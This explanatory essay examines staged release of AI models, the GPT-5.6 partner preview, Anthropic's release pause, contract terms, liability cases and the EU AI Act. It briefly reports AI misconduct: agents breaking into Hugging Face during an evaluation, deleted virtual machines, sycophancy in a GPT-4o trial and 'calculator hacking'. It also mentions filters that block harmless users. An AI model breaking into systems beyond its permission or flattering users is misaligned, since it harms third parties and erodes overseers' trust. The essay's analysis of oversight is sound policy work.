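In June 2026, the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials were worried about security because the newest models had become much better at finding software flaws.

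OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to around 20 companies, through its API and Codex. The company had known it might have to stagger the release, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected the government to approve each customer. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a procedure in which OpenAI shares names and the government gives feedback. OpenAI did not name the partners when the preview began (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026).

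During the 13-day preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the models, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Sources disagree about who made that decision. The headline of Moon (2026) is *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, and OpenAI said it had received a green light. But a White House official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that no permission was required and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

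According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company hoped to learn whether its safeguards would restrict misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. A partner preview is well suited to the second question because security professionals send the sort of request that a filter may mistake for an attack, and they know when it has done so.

OpenAI published little about the answers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview on the day of the release that the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The launch announcement, *GPT-5.6* (OpenAI, 2026), says that partners and expert organisations stress-tested the safeguards and helped to strengthen them, but it does not list the weaknesses they found.

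The most specific result is that the cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI concedes that they can also obstruct harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model in ChatGPT and Codex. But the tenfold figure compares the new model with older ones, not the public version with the one partners received. OpenAI published one version of the system card at the start of the preview and another in July, and both introductions describe the safeguards in the same words, as the company's most robust yet.

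Even a detailed list of changes would not show which testing led to them. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated attacks against its safeguards, and government and outside experts were also testing the models, none of which required customers. To credit the preview itself, OpenAI would have to show that partners found something the other testers had missed.

The launch announcement also included endorsements from twenty businesses, among them Shopify, Microsoft, Canva and Lovable, which makes a tool for building applications. OpenAI does not say whether they were the preview partners. Lovable reported that the model needed about 25% fewer steps to complete its users' tasks. That figure is useful to other customers as a measure of performance, but neither it nor the endorsements are evidence of how the model would behave in a toy or draft a hospital letter.

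### Pauses and internal reviews

Anthropic provides the strongest recent evidence that a provider will sometimes delay release. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of its most advanced new models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic had separately decided to delay training its next model, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted that decision.

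The pause applies to new models, so customers keep the ones they already use, and it may still allow Anthropic to offer a new model to selected partners. Unlike a delay of fixed length, it ends when a stated condition is met, though outsiders will need to know how much the filters have improved when Anthropic resumes. As of early December, the pause was only days old. It will test the fourth premise more strongly if competitors release better models while Anthropic's filters remain inadequate.

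OpenAI has added reviews at earlier stages. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Had it required one for the GPT-4o update, whoever wrote it would have had to explain why the expert testers' unease did not matter. A safety case helps only if the reviewers are willing to reject a weak argument, and they work for the company that wants to release the model.

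### Objections to restricted access

Firms in a preview gain an advantage over competitors. A software company that gets a better model two weeks early can rebuild its product while its rivals wait. When a government approves the list of firms, the advantage may also depend on political favour. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who had earlier called the US government's use of existing powers over AI models a "backdoor licensing regime". Critics of this informal system point out that it has no published criteria and no way to appeal, so a firm may never learn why it was excluded.

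A provider could reduce the unfairness by publishing entry requirements and choosing at random among the applicants who meet them. Random selection would also make the partners more like later customers, or at least like those willing to apply. It would be less suitable for a model that could help attackers, because the provider would then have good reason to prefer organisations it knows.

OpenAI itself raised a different objection to the GPT-5.6 preview. It argued that the government's process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems, and should not become the long-term norm. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound for defenders outside the preview.

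A hypothetical hospital needs four weeks to find and repair a flaw in its software once it has the new model. Each week, attackers have a 2% chance of exploiting the flaw without the model and a 5% chance with it. They get the model only when it is released to everyone.

| Release | Chance of a break-in before the repair |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the model at once | 18.5% |
| Two-week preview that includes the hospital | 13.3% |
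| Two-week preview that leaves the hospital out | 21.8% |

The preview protects the hospital that takes part, because it completes half of its repairs before attackers get the model. The excluded hospital is worse off than with an immediate release, because it still needs four weeks to make its repairs after the public launch and has spent two extra weeks exposed to ordinary attacks. With only 20 places in the preview, almost every hospital would be excluded. A few partners could still protect many others if they maintain widely used software and their repairs reach everyone who runs it.

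Restricted access also delays outside researchers. OpenAI used outside testers for GPT-5.6, but a provider that chooses its own testers influences which questions they ask. The consumer group that discovered the failures of AI toys worked without an invitation from OpenAI because it could buy the toys in a shop. Partners may also be reluctant to criticise a model publicly if they hope to get early access to the next one.

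Finally, limiting customers does not reduce the risks inside the provider. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident in August. The agents were running in a test rather than a customer's product, so having fewer customers would not have prevented the attack. Use by staff is also risky, as the deleted virtual machines show.

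A provider can also widen access in stages within the company, as OpenAI does with its review before staff use. Anthropic, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Internal stages need their own evidence, because an agent with access to the company's computers can cause harm that no customer preview would reveal.

### Learning through gradual public use

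OpenAI's general case for releasing models step by step rests on a view of how AI develops. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. On that view, developers can learn little from today's models about a later, dangerous one, and should treat today's models with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, an early model.

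OpenAI has since come to expect a series of steadily more useful systems, and it calls their gradual release "iterative deployment." If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, the failures people find in one help the provider make the next safer. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner. The unexpected misuse of GPT-3 supports part of this argument.

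The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agrees that releasing models gradually does more good than harm at present, provided that companies take proper precautions. But he disputes the assumption that progress is steady. He thinks several past models brought abrupt changes, and he expects more. A new ability could make existing safeguards fail and also make their failure far more dangerous. If that happened, a long run of harmless releases would have been a poor reason for a provider to feel confident.

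He also thinks it was reasonable for OpenAI to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, when nobody knew what the model would do in public. Holding it back let OpenAI find out while it could still switch the model off, and the caution looks foolish only because little happened. He thinks gradual release is worthwhile only if the provider uses it partly to work out when to stop. He adds that a company can reasonably move faster when it keeps control of the model, as it does with an API, because it has better options if something goes wrong.

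A release can also have effects that studies of its users would not measure. In thezvi's view, ChatGPT mattered mainly because it set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and companies that get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready influence their competitors. A provider could therefore fix every fault its early users report without reducing this kind of risk.

The two positions are closer than they first appear. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. It also expects that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and it might limit those to trusted users or release only the tools they produce. The two sides still disagree about how well one model's failures predict those of the next. So far, many categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT have recurred from one model to the next at measurable rates, but others, such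 as calculator hacking, have appeared for the first time in a new model.

### What would show that a stage worked

A provider should fix its criteria before each stage begins. For a preview like that of GPT-5.6, it might decide to continue only if filters block fewer than 1 in 200 legitimate security requests, and to stop if any partner obtains a complete working attack. Writing these limits down prevents the provider from deciding afterwards that whatever rate it found was low enough. The provider also needs to measure the failure that matters, which the GPT-4o trial did not do when it used users' approval as its criterion.

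The stage also needs enough varied use to find faults and to check that the corrections work. Suppose partners find a failure that occurs 4 times in 10,000 calls, and the provider believes it has halved the rate. To have an 80% chance of confirming this at the usual level of statistical significance, it would have to grade about 120,000 calls from each version. Those calls should come from many products, because calls from one coding tool would not show how often the same failure occurs in a companion chatbot.

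The most useful result to publish would be how many faults the stage missed. The provider would count the serious faults that it found during the stage and those that came to light only after wider release, leaving out any that a later update introduced:

Share caught = found during the stage ÷ (found during the stage + found later)

If partners found 30 faults and the public found another 20 in the following three months, the partner stage would have caught 60% of the known faults. The true share would be lower, because some faults would still be undiscovered. If a provider published this figure for several releases, customers could judge whether its stages were improving and whether 200 partners caught many more faults than 20 partners did.

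None of the three customer trials comes with enough information to do this calculation.

| Stage | Criteria set beforehand | Users | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form pilot | None in OpenAI's account | A small number of customers | One finding, without counts |
| GPT-4o A/B test | Users' reactions, with no measure of sycophancy | A small share of ChatGPT users | A detailed account, after the failure |
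| GPT-5.6 preview | Two questions, with no stated threshold | About 20 approved partners at first | Unspecified changes to the models and safeguards |

OpenAI explained the GPT-4o trial most fully, and only because it had gone wrong in public. When a stage prevents a failure, there is no incident to investigate, so outsiders will hear about successful stages only if providers publish what they found and changed. In 2022 OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. If providers published such statistics, along with the number of products and calls they covered, outsiders could compare the problems found during a preview with those customers found afterwards.

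## Who is responsible when a customer's product causes harm?

A failure that gets through every stage of release usually reaches people through a customer's product, which at least two companies helped to make. Their contract divides the cost of the harm between them. The law determines what an injured person can claim and what authorities can demand before anyone is hurt. Neither the contract nor the law necessarily puts the burden on the company that could most easily have prevented the harm.

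### What providers put in their contracts

In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold language models through APIs, published joint recommendations for providers (OpenAI, *Best practices for deploying language models*, 2022). They advised providers to ban harmful uses such as spam and fraud, to name fields that need extra scrutiny, and to enforce the rules with measures such as filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. They also recommended that providers document a model's known weaknesses and give safety advice for particular uses. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft contributed statements of support.

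The recommendations were voluntary, and the three companies expected to change them significantly. Only nine months later, OpenAI stopped reviewing applications before launch. The recommendations also left open who should pay when a product hurts someone.

Current contracts mostly favour the provider on this question. OpenAI's services agreement (2025) makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what end users do through the customer's application. The customer must also give accurate account details and may not resell or lease access to the account. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* let customers use its models to power products for their own users.

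OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review such advice before it reached a consumer, so a chatbot that answers patients instantly can't comply with it.

Contracts also contain indemnities, promises to cover another party's losses from a legal claim. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise to protect API customers against claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, one exception is for output that the customer has modified or combined with products from elsewhere. Read broadly, this exception could remove much of the protection, because most API customers combine the output with their own software.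 The promise also wouldn't cover the hospital firm if patients sued over a wrong dose, because their claim wouldn't be about intellectual property.

The clause that ConductAtlas quotes requires Anthropic's customers, in turn, to cover claims over the data they supply and over any use by them or their users that breaks Anthropic's rules. A business can therefore owe Anthropic money because of what one of its end users did.

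These clauses divide losses only between the companies that agreed to them. A patient has signed nothing with the provider, so the contract cannot remove any legal claim the patient has. An indemnity is also worth no more than the customer can pay. If a court orders a provider to pay $2 million and the responsible toymaker has $100,000 and no insurance, the provider bears most of the loss despite the indemnity.

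### Claims by the people who were harmed

The best-known decision on a company's chatbot is Moffatt v. Air Canada, from February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot.

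British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected that argument. It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The principle that a business is responsible for what its chatbot tells people applies naturally to a product built on an API. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the case can't be counted as a language model failure. The tribunal also did not have to consider whether a supplier should share the cost.

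Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida case, came closer to that question. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character's companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let the claims against Google proceed, including the argument that it was liable as the maker of a component. The ruling established only that the claims could succeed if her allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Google's role was also unusual, because Character's founders had developed related technology there and Google later rehired them. An ordinary provider with thousands of API customers could argue that it had far less involvement in any one product.

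In Europe, a revised product liability directive makes such claims easier to bring. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. It treats software as a product and allows claims against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. The injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, but normally must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Proving a fault in a language model may require records that only the companies hold.

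American regulators have so far focused on the companies that sell finished products. On 12 March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about toys with chatbots. Their letter (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) cites the tests in which a plush bear explained how to light a match. They asked the FTC to investigate toy companies for deceptive marketing and breaches of children's privacy law, and to seek court orders against misleading advertising where necessary.

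The senators also questioned why OpenAI, which warns that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, had agreed to work with the toymaker Mattel. But in *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, 2026), they asked for an investigation only of "Mattel and other toy companies", which they accused of selling toys as safe despite OpenAI's warning. This approach uses a provider's warning as evidence against its customers, but leaves open what the provider is responsible for when it also sells the underlying model to toymakers.

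The existing powers are also poorly suited to some failures. A law against deceptive marketing works well when a company advertises a toy as safe without evidence, but less well when the company makes no such promise and the toy still gives a child dangerous advice.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that authorities can enforce with fines, but it does not compensate injured people. The duties depend on a company's place in the supply chain. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes companies that provide the model, fine-tune it, integrate it into a product, or deploy the product in their own work. One company can have several of these roles. The table lists the main duties and their dates, including changes from July 2026.

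| Company | Main duties | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documents for authorities and customers, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | The same, plus evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
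| Business that supplies a chatbot | Making sure people know they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| Business that supplies a high-risk product, such as software for hiring | Risk management, testing, records and human oversight | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |

A provider counts as placing a model on the EU market when it sells access through an API, even if it is based elsewhere. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must give customers documents on the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and training data. These documents would help the hospital firm decide whether the model suits its product.

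According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a customer that changes a model can become the provider of a new one only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual test is whether the change took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

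Few API customers will come near that limit. If the original model took 10²⁵ floating point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If the share of computation is similar, a customer would typically use at most 10²³ operations, about 3% of the limit. Yet the Commission normally regards a newly trained language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations.

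A limit based on training computation is convenient for lawyers because a company can often estimate the amount. But computation is a poor measure of danger, since fine-tuning that takes little computation can remove a model's safeguards. Rewriting a system prompt involves no training, so it can never cross the limit, however much it changes the product.

Under a separate rule for products, a business takes on a supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk product, substantially modifies one, or changes another product's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment that took effect on 27 July, requires the original supplier to help the new one, including by providing technical documents, information about known failures, and access for testing. The original supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system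 is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A business that ignores such a statement has to meet the high-risk rules without the original supplier's help.

Companies that supply components of a high-risk product, including its AI model, must also agree in writing with the product's supplier on what information and technical access they will provide. The amendment made breaches of both cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. These duties are part of the rules on high-risk systems, which do not yet apply.

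Supervision is also divided between the European Commission and national authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises most products whose maker also developed the model. When a customer builds on another company's model, national authorities generally supervise the product and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority investigating a hospital's software can ask the AI Office to obtain technical documents from the model's provider, but an investigation that involves both will probably take longer.

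### What follows from 10,000 business users

A provider has the additional duties for systemic risk if its model matches the most advanced ones, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, using seven criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, abilities and number of registered end users. Another is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The Act presumes such an impact when the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The July amendment left this annex unchanged.

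Reaching 10,000 business customers meets one criterion but does not by itself classify the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the Commission "may" designate a model after considering the criteria, so it can also decline. The duty to notify the Commission concerns a model's capabilities, so a provider does not have to report its ten-thousandth business customer. If the Commission designates the model, the provider must meet the additional duties and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The provider can still sell to more customers after reaching 10,000, and reaching that number does not make it liable for their products.

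Ten thousand business customers is not many for a popular service. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023, though these were spread over several models and many countries. The most advanced models fall into the systemic-risk category anyway because of their training, so the 10,000 figure matters mainly for cheaper models that many businesses use.

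It is also a crude measure of exposure. Ten thousand one-person web shops would meet it, while a single business customer with 50 million end users would not. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, warns that counting API accounts probably understates how many people a model reaches, sometimes substantially. It proposes monthly reports that combine API accounts with the users of the products built on them.

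Even that count would omit some of the people at risk. Röttger and colleagues include only people who interact directly with a model, because otherwise they would have to include nearly every internet user. The count would therefore include the doctors who use the letter tool but not their patients.

The study mainly examines biases that do little damage in one conversation but could influence public opinion across millions. Röttger and colleagues consider such harm less severe than a catastrophe caused by a very capable model, but think it is almost certainly happening already. They leave aside the danger of using a model in a critical setting such as healthcare. Knowing that a model has 10,000 customers or 10 million users would not show whether one of the products built on it gives dangerous medical advice.

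### Rules for customers, providers or neither

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, consider how governments could deal with businesses that modify a model. Their definition covers fine-tuning and added software, and their examples include changes to prompts. The definition excludes businesses that use a model as it is.

A government could regulate customers directly by making them register, test the modified model, add safeguards or report incidents. The main argument for this is that customers know what their product is for and who uses it, and that an authority could act against a dangerous product without waiting for the provider. But a customer may not have enough access to the model to find or repair a fault. The cost of complying could also keep small firms out of the market. For example, a duty that costs $50,000 a year would take 10% of the revenue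 of a firm that earns $500,000, but 0.05% of the revenue of one that earns $100 million.

Applying such a duty to everyone would also waste money. If only 100 of a provider's 10,000 customers have products that could seriously injure someone, the rule would cost $5 million a year if limited to those 100, compared with $500 million for all 10,000. An authority would first have to find the 100, and a simple registration duty could help.

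Another option is to make providers control what customers do. This could include vetting customers, monitoring or limiting fine-tuning, and leaving a safety margin for likely modifications. There are fewer providers than customers, they know the model better, and many already do some of this. They also have a reason to correct faults that no single customer would pay to correct. If a defect costs each of 10,000 customers $500 a year and a repair costs $1 million, no customer would fund the repair alone, even though it would save customers a total of $5 million a year.

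However, providers can't foresee every modification. A provider that faces penalties for its customers' mistakes may also forbid useful changes or collect far more of their confidential data. Williams and colleagues add that an authority might be unable to act directly against a customer that evaded the provider's controls.

Governments could instead issue voluntary guidance and clarify how ordinary liability law applies. This approach costs small firms the least and avoids detailed rules that soon go out of date. Guidance could also influence what courts regard as reasonable care. But firms can ignore guidance, and lawsuits normally come after the harm. The injured person may also struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model.

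Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance for everyone and making any rules for providers account for the changes customers are likely to make to a model. Governments would directly regulate businesses that modify models only if modified models still caused enough harm. The direct rules would cover a business that modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reason to believe that the risk might have become unacceptable. The business would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective precautions.

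This proposal is a sensible way to spare small firms, but it relies on evidence that is hard to collect. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of harm from modified models, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. A government that waits for such cases could wrongly conclude from poor records that modified models are safe. The proposal also depends partly on what a business knows, so it could miss a firm that weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

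### A clinic changes its chatbot's instructions

Suppose a clinic in an EU country builds a chatbot on a provider's API to book appointments. In the system prompt, the clinic instructs the model to pass every medical question to a nurse. The nurses are overworked, so the clinic rewrites the prompt to let the chatbot answer questions about common medicines and tests the new version on ten easy questions. A patient who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The chatbot says yes, but the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, and the patient ends up in hospital.

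The clinic could have prevented this most easily. It knew its patients took prescription drugs, and it removed the safeguard. A pharmacist could have written better test questions in an afternoon. The provider could not have known that no nurse was checking the answers, even if it noticed the new prompt.

A contract with terms like OpenAI's also makes the clinic responsible for what happens under its account, and the unsupervised advice probably breaks the rule on medical advice. Under terms like Anthropic's, the clinic might also have to cover the provider's losses if the patient sued both. The patient can sue the clinic whatever the two companies agreed, and a court that followed the reasoning in the Air Canada case would not let the clinic blame the chatbot.

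Under the AI Act, the clinic has not become the provider of a new model, because it changed only the instructions, but its product may now fall into a different regulatory category. Arthur Cox, a law firm, reports that a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, and that human involvement doesn't remove that status. Software that books appointments is unlikely to be high-risk, but software that advises individual patients on medicines may be a medical device, and it would be high-risk if medical device law required an outside body to assess it. The AI Act's high-risk duties for such devices start only in August 2028, but medical device law already applies.

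The chatbot must already make clear to patients that they are talking to an AI system. Covington, another law firm, notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, suppliers must design their chatbots to do this. Such a notice might prompt a careful patient to ring the nurse, but it does not make the advice about ibuprofen any safer.

Different facts could move much of the responsibility away from the clinic:

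| Change to the facts | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The provider knew that the model often missed dangerous drug combinations and left this out of its documents | A much stronger case against the provider, though the clinic still removed the nurse |
| The provider replaced the model without notice, and the old version had answered correctly | Shared responsibility, depending on whether the clinic could have retested in time |
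| A software firm built the chatbot and changed the prompt in an update without telling the clinic | The clinic still answers to the patient but can try to recover the money from the firm |
| A nurse had reported a similar answer a week earlier and the clinic did nothing | A stronger case against the clinic |

To establish which of these happened, a court would need the old and new prompts, the date of the change, the model version and the full conversation. The clinic may have overwritten its old prompt. The provider may have deleted the conversation after 30 days, or never stored it. The patient may have only a screenshot, which shows what the chatbot advised but not why.
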